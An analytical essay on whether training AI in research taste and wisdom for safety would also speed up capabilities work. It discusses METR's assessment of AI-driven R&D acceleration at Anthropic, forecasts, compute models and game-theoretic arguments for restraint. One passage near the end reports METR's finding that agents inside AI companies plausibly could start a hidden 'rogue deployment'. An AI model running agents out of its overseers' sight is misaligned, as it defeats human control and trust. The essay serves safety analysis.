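Training a model in safety research would spill over most into capabilities research if it mainly taught experimental habits that the model lacked. Spillover would also be large if the safety work concerned training methods, as in the weak-to-strong study, because capabilities researchers use many of the same facts. Training on facts about how models deceive people or evade monitors should spill over less. Training in wisdom about when to stop should also spill over less, if it can be separated from research skill at all.

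The benefit of adding safety data also depends on how much capabilities data a company already has. In Tong and colleagues' study, adding about 645,000 pairs from other fields to the computer science pairs raised computer science accuracy by only about 1 point on average across eight models, and two of the models got worse. A company that already trains its AI on its own capabilities experiments might gain little from adding safety experiments, even if those would have taught an untrained model a lot. The safety experiments could still help if they taught good habits that the company's own data didn't.

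None of these studies trained a model on safety judgment and then measured its capabilities research. An easy first experiment could use data like that of Wen and colleagues, which already covers both safety and other topics. Researchers could train one model only on pairs about jailbreaking and alignment, a second on the same number of pairs about making models more efficient, and a third on pairs from an unrelated field such as economics. They would then test all three on other efficiency pairs. If the safety and economics models improved equally, they had probably learned only the format of the test.

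A more convincing experiment would test the same three models on tasks like TasteVal's and measure how much GPU time each saved. It would need far more than TasteVal's eight tasks, since a single round of training might change the compute multiplier by only 10 or 20 percent, much less than TasteVal can detect. Researchers would also need to measure the same models' safety judgment, to weigh the spillover against the improvement in safety.

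## Observations from inside AI companies

Inside an AI company, judgment, coding and computing power all change at once, so it is easier to tell that research has sped up than why. The closest outside look is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as it used to, and that AI causes perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration.

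### How METR measured the pace

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that a small METR team spent 11 weeks on the assessment and interviewed about 15 employees. Anthropic gave the team staffing data, employee surveys, figures on training compute and benchmark scores for models it hadn't released.

The published estimate, which uses Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, is that Anthropic's pace roughly doubled after October 2025. A company's pace would double if its best model gained 10 index points in one year and 20 in the next. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. Different ways of analyzing the benchmarks give 1.1 to 2.9 times, and including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4 times.

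Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the public models alone would fit either a lasting increase in pace or a single jump when Claude Mythos arrived. When the unreleased internal models are included, a single jump no longer fits, and the estimate rises from about 1.7 to about 1.9. A jump could come from one good discovery or one unusually large training run, while a feedback loop would produce a faster trend.

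METR's estimate applies to what it calls "well specified tasks", according to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, Associated Press, 2026). Most of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so a model could gain many index points without getting better at choosing what to study.

### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't public, but METR could disclose that a redaction had happened and whether a finding depended on the redacted material. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other developers go faster.

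The redactions cover the parts that matter most for research taste. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, notes that the public version omits METR's reasons for crediting AI with the acceleration. Cotra works at METR but was not on the project and hadn't seen the full text. The analysis of possible bottlenecks is also missing, although METR said it found nothing obvious that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Readers outside Anthropic therefore have to take the 80 percent figure largely on trust. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

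METR doesn't accept payment for its assessments, though AI companies give it access to their models. Anthropic's known earlier statements suggest that it wasn't trying to look fast, which is a more natural worry because it was about to sell shares to the public. In August it said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of this statement put the central estimate just below 2 and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators.

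Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI helped much, if AI is plausibly the cause. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

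### How much faster the researchers would have to be

Doubling a company's pace takes much more than doubling its researchers' speed. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration, so the extra progress has to come from better software. To double total progress, software has to improve three times as fast if it normally accounts for half of all progress, or 2.5 times as fast if it normally accounts for two-thirds.

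Better software in turn takes both labor and experiment compute. Cotra assumes that the two matter about equally, so software progress rises with the square root of labor. Making software progress 2 to 3 times as fast then requires 4 to 9 times as much labor. Faster research also uses up the easy improvements sooner, so Cotra's rough guess is that a 10-fold gain in labor is needed by October. This gain is equivalent to giving every researcher ten working days for each calendar day, which would help far more than hiring ten times as many people.

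Anthropic's employees reported something similar in informal Slack polls, which they answered with emoji. The reported speed-up reached 12x in October. METR treats these polls as very loose evidence. METR (2026) had already criticized an earlier staff survey in May for its small sample and the framing of its questions, and warned that people find such questions hard to answer accurately. In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 people on its research teams, who reported a median gain of 4x from Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic said the real gain was probably somewhat lower.

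Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* proposes a stricter definition of such productivity figures. A fourfold gain would mean that Anthropic would be equally happy to lose all AI assistance if its technical staff instead did everything four times as fast, including meetings and thinking. A gain that large is very unlikely, according to the essay. Finishing one report in a fifth of the usual time doesn't make someone five times as fast at everything. The similarity between Cotra's 10 and the employees' 12 could easily be a coincidence.

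### Forecasts after the METR report

METR's estimate surprised the AI Futures Project. In the November 2026 update, Lifland and colleagues converted it to a 1.7-times acceleration due to AI alone, which is about 80 percent of a doubling on a logarithmic scale (2^0.8 ≈ 1.74). That is five months ahead of their *AI 2027* scenario. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model, Kokotajlo's, gave less than a 4 percent chance of an effect that large by November.

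All the forecasters in the update now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will be better than top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. They used several methods to arrive at the new dates.

| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
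| Extend employees' reports of how much AI speeds them up | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how far AI has automated its research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growing effect of each capability point on research speed | July or December 2027 |
| Keep only the AI Futures Model simulations that match the 1.7 times | February 2027 |

The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because most of these methods start from METR's estimate or Anthropic's own figures. An error in either could make several of the dates wrong.

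Nobody measured the research taste of Anthropic's internal models for this forecast. In the median simulation that matches the 1.7 times speedup, AI taste equals that of a median researcher by September 2026, but this figure is inferred from the speedup, which the simulation can reproduce only if taste is about that good. If something else caused the acceleration, the inference about taste fails.

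Keeping only the matching simulations also treats an uncertain estimate as a fact. Suppose the model gives a 4 percent chance to an acceleration of at least 1.7 times, and METR's evidence is ten times as likely if that is true as if it isn't. The chance then rises to about 29 percent, so a smaller acceleration is still more likely. A forecaster who trusts the old model less would put the chance higher. Lifland and colleagues evidently trust it less, since they devote much of their update to looking for reasons why it was wrong.

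Others who take METR's findings seriously are more cautious about the date. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 not far below 50 percent.

### Tadepalli's case for experiment compute

Tadepalli (2026), an economist who at first largely endorsed METR's findings, objects in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* that Anthropic may simply have run more experiments. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the main cause, but not faster growth in experiment compute.

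The calculation uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, in which software progress is proportional to

(labor)^0.55 × (experiment compute)^0.45

Twice the expected experiment compute would make software progress about 1.37 times as fast. Because software is only part of overall progress, Tadepalli estimates that overall progress would be 1.24 times as fast, without any extra help from AI.

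Tadepalli also argues that the extra compute was probably there. When AI makes researchers more productive, each of them can make good use of more chips, so it would be strange for a company to keep their experiment budget on its old trend. In a follow-up, *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) assumes that Anthropic raised its experiment compute in proportion to the gain from AI, and finds that AI's share of the acceleration then falls below half.

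According to the formula, Anthropic would need about 5.3 times the labor to make software progress 2.5 times as fast if experiment compute stayed fixed, but only 2.5 times the labor if experiment compute also grew 2.5 times. The smaller figure is much easier to believe, given that the staff polls are weak evidence.

This argument is about what a sensible company would do, and it doesn't establish how many chips Anthropic's researchers actually had. METR's 80 percent could also still be right, depending on what counts as a cause. If Anthropic bought the extra chips because AI had made its researchers more productive, then without AI it would have had neither the extra labor nor the extra chips. But a limit on experiment compute would then slow AI development more than METR's figure suggests, which would matter to a regulator who wanted to slow it down.

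Tadepalli also argues that the labor gains are too large to be true. Under the same formula, a company whose researchers were seven times as fast because of AI would rather lose 91 percent of its experiment compute, or fire 98 percent of its researchers, than lose the AI. Tadepalli doubts that Anthropic's staff would agree with either comparison.

OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep using the newest models instead of GPT-5.2. The median researcher would give up 30 percent of the team's compute or 40 percent of its headcount. With 30 percent less compute, the formula gives about 85 percent of the original progress, so labor would have to be about 1.3 times as productive to make up the loss. Tadepalli calculates that a productivity gain of that size would speed up overall progress by only 10 to 12 percent.

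The gap between 1.3 and 7 is smaller than it looks, because the OpenAI figure is relative to GPT-5.2, which was already useful. If GPT-5.2 had made researchers 1.5 times as fast as they were without AI, the total would be close to 2. OpenAI's researchers may also have gained less from AI than Anthropic's. Even so, people probably inflate their answers less when asked what they would give up than when asked to name a multiple, and the answer to the first question suggests a much smaller effect.

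Google's recent progress is some further evidence that AI assistance does not yet determine which company leads. Tadepalli had expected better internal models to keep Anthropic and OpenAI ahead of Google DeepMind, but its newest models have closed much of the public gap. If AI assistance were already decisive, a company with weaker assistants should have found it hard to catch up. However, Google may have had better internal models than outsiders knew, and its large supply of chips could also have helped.

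### Claude's next step and the researcher's

None of this tests AI judgment directly. The best published attempt by an AI company to do so is in *When AI builds itself*, by Anthropic's research institute. Anthropic took real sessions from January to March 2026 in which its researchers worked with Claude on an open-ended problem, such as finding out why a training run kept crashing. It picked out 129 moments when the researcher had taken an unhelpful direction before the work got back on track.

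Claude models saw only the work up to that moment and proposed a next step. Another copy of Claude, which knew how the session had turned out, judged whether the model's step or the researcher's was better. The judge preferred the model's step 51 percent of the time for Opus 4.5, the company's best model in November 2025, and 64 percent of the time for Claude Mythos Preview, its best model in April 2026.

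All 129 moments were ones where the researcher had made a poor choice, so the 64 percent doesn't mean that Claude has better judgment than Anthropic's researchers. Anthropic says this isn't a like-for-like comparison. The judge was also shown that the researcher's idea had failed, while nobody had tried Claude's, which may tilt the result further toward Claude. The judge might also favor suggestions that sound like its own.

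As a check, Anthropic also tested 127 other moments when the researcher's next move had been strong. The judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 percent of the time, so it wasn't automatically favoring Claude. If Mythos Preview's suggestions win 64 percent of the time against poor choices and 20 percent against strong ones, about two-thirds of a researcher's choices would have to be poor for the model to win half the time. If one choice in five were poor, the model would win about 29 percent of the time.

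The comparison between models is better evidence, because every model was tested on the same moments. A rise from 51 to 64 percent is fairly large for five months, although each figure has a margin of error of about 8 points. The skill is experimental taste, since someone had already chosen the problem. It could be valuable well before a model matches researchers overall, because a model that often spots a better path could warn a researcher who is about to waste a week. The researcher would still have to decide when to follow the model's advice, without knowing in advance which moments are the bad ones.

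### Who chooses the research

Anthropic says people still have the advantage in research taste, which includes choosing which problems matter, which results to trust and when to abandon an approach. TasteVal's experts were also better than the models at the last two. Claude does much of the remaining work. By May 2026, it was writing more than 80 percent of the code added to Anthropic's main codebase. Its success rate on the most open-ended coding tasks, as judged by another copy of Claude, had risen by 50 percentage points in six months to 76 percent. In one such task, Claude took about two hours to find an obscure setting that was crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer would normally have needed two or three days to find it.

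Two new bottlenecks have appeared. People can't review code as fast as Claude writes it, so Anthropic now has Claude check every proposed change first. Employees also come up with far more ideas, tools and projects than the company can pursue. The second bottleneck is close to what the argument about research taste predicts.

Anthropic argues that its research would keep accelerating even if Claude never developed good taste, because people would spend their time setting directions while Claude did everything else. It estimates that setting directions is a single-digit percentage of the work. If the share were 8 percent, for example, one person could direct at most 12.5 times as many projects as before, though all those projects would still need compute for experiments.

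OpenAI's experience is more uneven. Its *Research acceleration* (November 2026) covers how much its researchers use AI agents, how the researchers spend their time and what they produce. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that the agents completed 46 percent of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. They succeeded at 79 percent of checks on training runs but failed at 75 percent of complex coding tasks for inference, the running of finished models. Some researchers' agents cost as much as $23,000 a day.

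The agents are good at watching training runs, which takes some judgment about what looks wrong, but they still fail at some difficult engineering. These results suggest that the work left for people includes engineering as well as judgment. OpenAI says that people remain central to AI development.

Letting agents make more of the decisions would also raise questions about control. For its first Frontier Risk Report, METR examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), METR concluded that agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without people knowing. backlist's copy of METR's announcement, *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, adds that the companies could decide which non-public evidence appeared in the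 report. The assessment concerned deliberate harm by agents, not the speed of research, but the two are connected because an agent that picks experiments and assigns chips has more chances to misuse them than one that only writes code on request.

### Separating judgment from labor and compute

You can't tell from a measured acceleration alone which input caused it. Suppose a company's software progress has become 2.5 times as fast. The table uses Greenblatt's formula and multiplies the result by research taste, as in the AI Futures Model. Each row is enough to explain the whole acceleration, with every input measured against its earlier trend.

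| Explanation | Research taste | Labor | Experiment compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labor alone | 1 | 5.3 | 1 |
| Compute alone | 1 | 1 | 7.7 |
| Taste alone | 2.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Labor and compute | 1 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| All three | 1.3 | 1.9 | 1.9 |

METR's estimate of AI's share also doesn't distinguish among most of these rows. The 80 percent could come from writing code faster, suggesting better experiments, or both. Employees' reports mix the two as well. For example, a researcher who skips a useless experiment on an AI assistant's advice saves a week, and will probably report that as a gain in speed.

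Labor and compute together seem the most likely main explanation. Anthropic's evidence is strongest for coding and for running experiments that someone else has specified, and the company says its researchers still have better taste. Experiment compute probably grew too, given Tadepalli's argument. Better experimental taste may have contributed, since models improved quickly at it during 2026, but a figure like the 1.3 in the last row is a guess. Nothing in these accounts suggests AI strategic taste contributed much.

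If that's right, Anthropic has roughly doubled its pace while people still make most of the important choices. This counts against the idea that AI research can't accelerate much until AI has good judgment, though judgment may still matter for further acceleration. In the formula behind the table, matching the effect of a 10 percent improvement in taste would take 19 percent more labor or 24 percent more experiment compute.

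To find out how much judgment contributes, AI companies could record who proposed each experiment, how many GPU hours it used and whether the result went into a later model. Better taste should reduce the GPU hours needed for each useful improvement, but fewer bugs would do the same, and harder problems would hide the effect. In a cleaner test, AI would select the experiments in a randomly chosen half of the projects, and both halves would have the same coding agents and number of chips.

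## Arguments over whether wisdom for safety can be kept separate

AI companies already have commercial reasons to want better research judgment. People who want wiser AI for safety hope to get it without also speeding up companies' research. Whether this is possible depends on how much wisdom and research taste have in common, and on what companies would do with or without wiser AI.

### What wisdom includes that research taste does not

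Choosing a good experiment doesn't require asking whether its goal is worth reaching, so an AI system could in principle get better at answering that question without getting better at choosing experiments.

In *Imagining and building wise machines*, Johnson, Karimi and colleagues (2024) describe wisdom as a set of strategies for problems that calculation can't solve. The values at stake may have no common scale, or nobody may be able to assign probabilities to the outcomes. In one example, a mother draws on her experience to explain to her children, who are fighting over money, why they should compromise now for the sake of their relationship later. Rules of thumb help in such cases, but they often conflict, so a wise person also has to manage them. This takes metacognition, or thinking about one's own thinking, such as noticing what one doesn't know, asking someone who does, and checking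 whether a rule has led to an absurd result.

Johnson and colleagues distinguish two kinds of metacognition. One kind, which includes monitoring one's memory and checking one's reasoning, improves results on well-structured tasks with clear right answers. The other, perspectival metacognition, is for questions where several viewpoints conflict and none is simply wrong. If the distinction also holds in AI systems, training the perspectival kind should do little for research with a clear score. It might even slow research down, since one strategy Johnson and colleagues suggest is a bias toward inaction, which means holding back from an action if it risks harm according to any one of several human norms, even if the norms disagree.

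Leong's *Some Preliminary Notes on the Promise of a Wisdom Explosion* makes a bolder case for separation. In a wisdom explosion, gains in wisdom would lead to further gains, as gains in intelligence would in an intelligence explosion. Leong finds this plausible because wiser people are better at telling good advice from bad and at noticing which assumptions to question. It might also need only fairly weak AI models, since the wisest people aren't all exceptionally intelligent. The improving system would include people as well as AI, perhaps across several organizations. Much of the gain could then be in how people work together, which a company couldn't simply copy into its next model.

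Leong also argues that reckless developers are less likely to want wisdom, especially if they have to give up some capabilities to get it. They would also find it harder to build, in Leong's view, because the people involved need some wisdom to start with. In a footnote, Leong concedes that models gain a lot from thinking longer, as OpenAI's o1 showed, and that this makes it less likely that wisdom will arrive at a lower level of capability than an intelligence explosion.

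These notes were part of an entry that won $4,000 in the competition on automating wisdom and philosophy that Cotton-Barratt had announced. The competition drew 90 entries, according to AI Impacts' *Winners of the Essay competition on the Automation of Wisdom and Philosophy*. Rudolf Laine won the top prize of $7,000. His account of wisdom gives a different reason to expect that wisdom for safety can be kept separate. Laine distinguishes searching through options on the spot from applying the results of past experience and computation, and argues that a lot of wisdom depends on the latter. An arrow-maker who follows a design refined over many generations doesn't need to work out why the arrows fly straight. If wisdom is mostly stored experience, wisdom about governments comes from the history of governments and would be little help in planning a training run.

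David Manley, a philosopher and one of the judges, objected that people can follow a tradition wisely or blindly. In Manley's view, a wise person can give reasons to think the tradition still applies. That brings wisdom closer to good reasoning in general, which would also help with experiments. Laine's account also has trouble with AI policy, as Laine partly acknowledges, because stored experience is less useful when things change quickly, and nobody has experience of governing a world with AI systems smarter than people. Laine suggests using AI to simulate such situations, but an AI that can build good models of unfamiliar systems would also be useful to AI researchers.

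### Understanding the world and building technology

In Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024), Lukas Finnveden tries to draw the line by subject instead. Finnveden would like AI's ability to understand the world to develop ahead of its ability to build new technologies, and counts forecasting, policy, geopolitical strategy and philosophy as understanding, and coding, biological research, robotics and AI research as building.

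Finnveden sees four differences between developing technology and improving understanding that might let people advance one without the other. Work on technology usually gets better feedback from tests, and precise mathematical models help it more. It also divides more neatly into specialties, whereas understanding a political crisis takes messy information from many fields. Finally, it is less political, so correcting for political bias matters less. Finnveden says all four differences have exceptions but hold often enough to affect which methods work best. Finnveden also suspects, but is not confident, that it would be good for understanding to get ahead of technology.

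Experimental taste fits well among the skills for building AI, but strategic taste doesn't, even though it is also part of AI research. A company deciding whether to spend a year on a new model architecture is mostly making a forecast. It gets slow feedback, has no precise model of what will happen, and has to weigh rumors about competitors along with technical results and chip prices. An AI system trained to excel at forecasting and strategy could therefore help most with the part of AI research where today's models seem weakest.

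How much that would matter is uncertain. *6 Potential Misconceptions about AI Intellectuals* includes a rough guess that a firm with a 10 percent better strategist might become only 5 percent more effective per year, because better ideas about where to go next wouldn't help much. That would still compound to 28 percent over five years. The 5 percent figure is only an illustration, and it would be too low if strategic taste turned out to be the main bottleneck.

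### Skills that serve any goal

Some parts of wisdom would be more useful to a capabilities researcher than others. Judgment about aims seems the easiest to keep separate from capabilities research, because it depends on what people value and a company can ignore it. Knowing when to stop is only partly separable. Every company wants an AI that can cancel a failing training run, because that saves GPU time, but canceling a dangerous project costs the company money. An AI could be excellent at canceling failing runs and never consider canceling dangerous projects.

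Noticing the limits of one's knowledge is the hardest part of wisdom to keep separate. Training an AI to doubt itself when it should would help it avoid overconfident safety claims, but also make it less likely to mistake luck for progress, a weakness of the models in TasteVal. Johnson and colleagues expect wise metacognition to make AI systems more reliable, less biased and better at handling new situations. These benefits would also improve an automated AI researcher.

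The overlap may extend beyond good habits. In *Towards the Operationalization of Philosophy & Wisdom*, which won $6,000 in the same competition, Ruthenis argues that philosophy consists mainly of finding new concepts that divide a confusing subject into parts people can study separately. Chemists did this when they stopped explaining fire by a substance called phlogiston. Ruthenis thinks the same mental process drives research that opens a new field or paradigm, and mentions a bet on an untested approach to AI research as a business example. If Ruthenis is right, an AI good enough at philosophy to settle deep questions about values might also be good at inventing a successor to the transformer.

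The judges doubted that Ruthenis's definition covers all of philosophy. Manley said it describes one characteristic thing that philosophers do, as do other theorists such as physicists, and Bradford Saad thought it captured a fairly narrow aspect at best. If they are right, philosophy and AI research overlap less than the definition implies. However, the shared part would matter most for spillover, since no model in TasteVal invented a new method.

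Wei Dai asks most directly whether wisdom can be separated from capabilities, in a comment on *Good AI Epistemics as an Offramp from the Intelligence Explosion* (2026). AI systems need far more data than people do to learn the same thing, so they train on enormous amounts. This works for games, mathematics and code, where data and feedback are plentiful, but much less well for philosophy or long-range strategy. AI could catch up in those fields by learning from as little data as people do, but that would be an enormous advance in capabilities. Dai asks whether AI can reason well in fields with little data without that advance and, if not, how to keep people who work on reasoning from succeeding before the world is ready.

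The essay's author, who signs as Ben, accepts that the problem is real and suggests two approaches that don't change the learning method. People could pay for large collections of carefully judged examples of reasoning about unclear questions. They could also build systems around existing models, such as structured debates, though Ben thinks this is less likely to improve the models themselves. The skills would still overlap under either approach, because a model trained on good examples of weighing evidence might also weigh experimental evidence better. But the spillover would be much smaller than from a breakthrough in learning.

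Companies' choices can make safety work grow more slowly than capabilities work even when better research judgment helps both equally. Suppose a company uses 10 percent of its research chips for safety and 90 percent for capabilities, and better judgment makes every chip 20 percent more productive. If the company then moves one percentage point of its chips from safety to capabilities because the returns there look so good, safety work grows by 8 percent and capabilities work by 21 percent.

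### Comparing the gains for safety and capabilities

Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt (2025), in *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security*, treat spillover as a drawback to weigh, not as a sufficient reason to avoid this work. Some tools are so far from core AI research that they affect it only indirectly. Automated negotiation, for example, could add to general excitement and attract investment, or it could draw talented people away from other AI work, but either effect would probably be tiny. Automating research in one field is different, because the methods may help automate research in another. For such tools, they compare the benefit of having the tool sooner with how much better prepared the world would be if AI arrived later.

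Part of that comparison comes down to simple arithmetic. Suppose safety researchers do *R* units of work a month, and AI will reach some dangerous level of capability in *T* months. They will have done *R* × *T* units by then. If better judgment raises the rate of safety work by a fraction *s* and the rate of capabilities progress by a fraction *c*, the monthly output becomes *R* × (1 + *s*) but the time left shrinks to *T* / (1 + *c*). The safety work done before the dangerous level therefore changes by a factor of

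(1 + *s*) / (1 + *c*)

The last column of the table assumes that the dangerous level was originally 33 months away.

| Gain for safety (*s*) | Gain for capabilities (*c*) | Safety work done in time | Time left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 10% | 1.18 times | 30 months |
| 20% | 20% | 1.00 times | 27.5 months |
| 20% | 30% | 0.92 times | 25.4 months |

Safety researchers get more done in time whenever *s* is larger than *c*, even if *c* is large. Carlsmith's *AI for AI safety* (2025) recommends something close to this. The paper describes a feedback loop in which better AI speeds up capabilities research, and another in which safe access to better AI improves the methods and institutions that keep AI safe. Carlsmith wants the safety loop to outpace or restrain the capabilities loop. If AI does most of the capabilities research while safety still depends on human labor, Carlsmith expects people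 to lose control of AI fairly quickly unless they hold capabilities back. On this view, refusing to use AI judgment for safety would mean giving up the most powerful tool available while capabilities researchers remain free to use it.

A company gets more capable AI researchers every time it improves its models, but it gets more safety work only if someone decides to assign AI to it.

Nobody has measured *s* or *c* for any method of training judgment. If *s* is between 10 and 50 percent and *c* is between 5 and 30 percent, the factor could range from 0.85 to 1.43. One reason to hope for a high *s* is that AI judges hard-to-check safety proposals so poorly that it has a lot of room to improve. But treating *c* as fixed underestimates it if faster research produces models with still better research taste, as in the feedback loops that forecasters model.

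The formula also assumes that better judgment speeds up all safety work, which isn't true of safeguards that need calendar time. A law needs hearings, votes and a period for companies to comply, and regulators have to hire inspectors. In the table's best case, safety researchers do 18 percent more work, but the time available for passing laws falls from 33 months to 30. A law that takes 32 months from first draft to enforcement would then come into force two months after the dangerous level instead of one month before it.

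Many safeguards need both research and waiting. Suppose researchers need 13 months to develop a reliable safety test, and governments then need 20 months to make it compulsory. Without better judgment, the rule takes effect after 33 months, just in time. Now suppose better judgment speeds up safety research by 30 percent and capabilities research by 10 percent. The test takes 10 months to develop and the rule takes effect after 30 months, which is again just in time because faster capabilities research has moved the deadline up by three months. If the legal stage made up a larger share of the original 33 months, the rule would be late, even though safety research gained three times as much speed as capabilities research.

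Larger accelerations make it much harder for legislation to keep up. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes AI that could compress decades of scientific and technological development into years or months. At ten times the usual speed, 20 years' worth of technical progress would happen during a two-year legislative process. Leong notes that government processes aren't designed for a technology that moves as fast as AI.

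AI might shorten the legal stage somewhat. Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) proposes tools that could help many parties negotiate without revealing confidential information, and others that could check whether countries are keeping to a treaty. These might save months of talks, but they would do less to reduce delays from election calendars, court challenges or the time people need to trust a new institution.

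### Would companies build research taste anyway?

One reply to the worry about spillover is that companies will develop research taste whatever safety researchers do, because it saves them experiment compute. If so, a safety project that improved research taste as a side effect would change little.

A safety project should therefore be compared with what would have happened without it. Suppose a company's own work would raise the rate of capabilities progress by 30 percent and the rate of safety progress by only 10 percent. The ratio of safety progress to capabilities progress is then multiplied by 1.10/1.30, or 0.85. If a safety project raises the capabilities gain to 32 percent and the safety gain to 35 percent, the multiplier becomes 1.02. The project added only two percentage points to the capabilities gain and turned a relative loss for safety into a small gain, but someone who blamed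 it for the whole 32 percent would want to stop it.

Safety research that speeds up capabilities does some harm even if companies would have made the same discovery later. If safety researchers discover how to train research taste six months before a company would have, and the discovery makes capabilities progress 30 percent faster, the company makes 7.8 months' worth of progress in those six months. After that, the company would have had the discovery anyway, so the lasting effect is that every later milestone comes about 1.4 months earlier. This is much less harmful than a permanent acceleration, provided the early lead doesn't itself speed up later progress.

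The same reasoning can also imply smaller benefits. If companies would soon build everything that safety researchers could, the researchers would cause little spillover but also achieve little. Forethought's *Can AI do philosophy?* raises the possibility that more advanced AI will be competent at philosophy without anyone making a special effort. Finnveden worries that commercial investment will dwarf early work on AI reasoning, or that general methods with more computing power will overtake it.

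The reply supports safety work only if companies want research taste and neglect wisdom, and there is some support for this. Forethought's paper estimates that outsiders may be able to speed up the most obviously profitable AI applications by only weeks or a few months, but less profitable ones by many months or even years. In a comment on Forethought's *AI for Epistemics*, a reader says AI is improving rapidly in mathematics and coding, where computers can check the answers, but barely improving at judging whether a paper in an unfamiliar field is sound. The reader expects companies to extend the training that works to every field with quick feedback and leave philosophy and long-range strategy behind.

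But this reply works best if the skills are separable, even though it seems not to depend on that. Wisdom that companies neglect has to be different from the judgment they want. If the skills are almost entirely the same, companies will supply the wisdom along with the taste, and safety researchers can mainly affect the timing. Even that might be worthwhile. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt point out that a temporary head start can matter if it comes at a crucial moment, such as the months when a government is deciding how to regulate a new kind of AI.

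Safety researchers can also change companies' incentives by accident. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt recommend demonstrating the value of neglected applications so that others invest in them. This is good advice for a fact-checking tool, but demonstrating that a cheap training method halved the GPU time for experiments would attract investment in AI capabilities. Finnveden seems aware of the problem. Training models on data written by other models would help build forecasting systems, but Finnveden advises against working on it because it would be so useful for capabilities, and expects companies to explore it on their own.

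Finnveden's plan still contains a tension. The essay recommends starting some of the work inside AI companies, partly because their leaders' decisions matter so much. This would bring good advice to its most important audience, but it would also put a system that is good at strategy within easy reach of the people who plan the next model.

Johnson and colleagues make a broader version of the counterfactual argument. They concede that building wise AI would add risks if the alternative were to halt all AI progress. Since the actual alternative is rapid progress without wisdom, they consider the attempt clearly worth making. This argument is convincing if making AI wiser speeds up its development only a little, but it leaves open how much extra speed would be too much.

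### Could wiser AI persuade developers to slow down?

Another reply is that wise AI would help people slow down, despite the spillover. Wei Dai's *Increasing AI Strategic Competence as a Safety Approach* (2026) describes AI systems that become good enough at strategy to realize that using AI to improve AI is too dangerous for now, because they aren't good enough at alignment or philosophy. They then help people arrange a global pause. Dai had earlier focused on making AI better at philosophy but came to think this might be too hard. Strategy has a clearer target, and AI companies can train its simpler forms more easily. That also makes spillover more likely, since a company can use an AI that is good at strategy to plan its research.

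In terms of time alone, a pause could make up for quite a lot of spillover. A 10 percent faster pace would shorten 33 months to 30. If better advice had a one-in-four chance of producing a 12-month pause, the expected delay would be three months, offsetting the loss. The months gained might also be more valuable than those lost. Carlsmith argues that the best time to hold back is when AI can greatly help with safety but can't yet overpower humanity. Carlsmith also warns that a plan to race ahead and stop at the last moment is suspect, because nobody can be sure that the people in charge will stop.

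Whether anyone would take the advice depends on why developers are rushing. Finnveden thinks most of the danger comes from mistakes that powerful people would avoid if they understood the risks. If they had well-calibrated beliefs about the chance of AI taking over, Finnveden's estimate of that chance would more than halve. If Finnveden is right, accurate advice would be extremely valuable.

Carlsmith's *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026) gives a simple example of how beliefs can change the incentives. (Carlsmith works at Anthropic but writes the essay in a personal capacity.) Two countries are deciding whether to rush toward superintelligence. If your country builds it first, the chance of human extinction is 50 percent, and if the rival does, it is 60 percent. If both go slowly, the chance is 10 percent, and neither side dominates afterward.

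Suppose that extinction is worth 0, a world your country leads is worth 1, a world the rival leads is worth 0.5, and a shared world is worth 0.75. If the rival goes slowly, going slowly is worth 0.9 × 0.75, or about 0.68, while rushing is worth only 0.5. If the rival is rushing and would otherwise win, staying slow is worth 0.4 × 0.5, or 0.2, so rushing is better. So each country does best by doing what the other does. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts. But in a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by rushing whatever the other does.

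A country might value a world it led at 1 and a world shared with its rival at 0.75. If it believed the chance of extinction was 5 percent if it rushed and 1 percent if both went slowly, it would rush even if its rival held back, because 0.95 is more than 0.99 × 0.75. If the true figures were Carlsmith's, a trusted adviser could correct the mistake and make mutual restraint possible. But advice can't do much to change values. With Carlsmith's figures, and a shared world valued halfway between one the country led and one its rival led, a country that valued a rival-led world at less than about 0.11 would rush however well it understood the danger.

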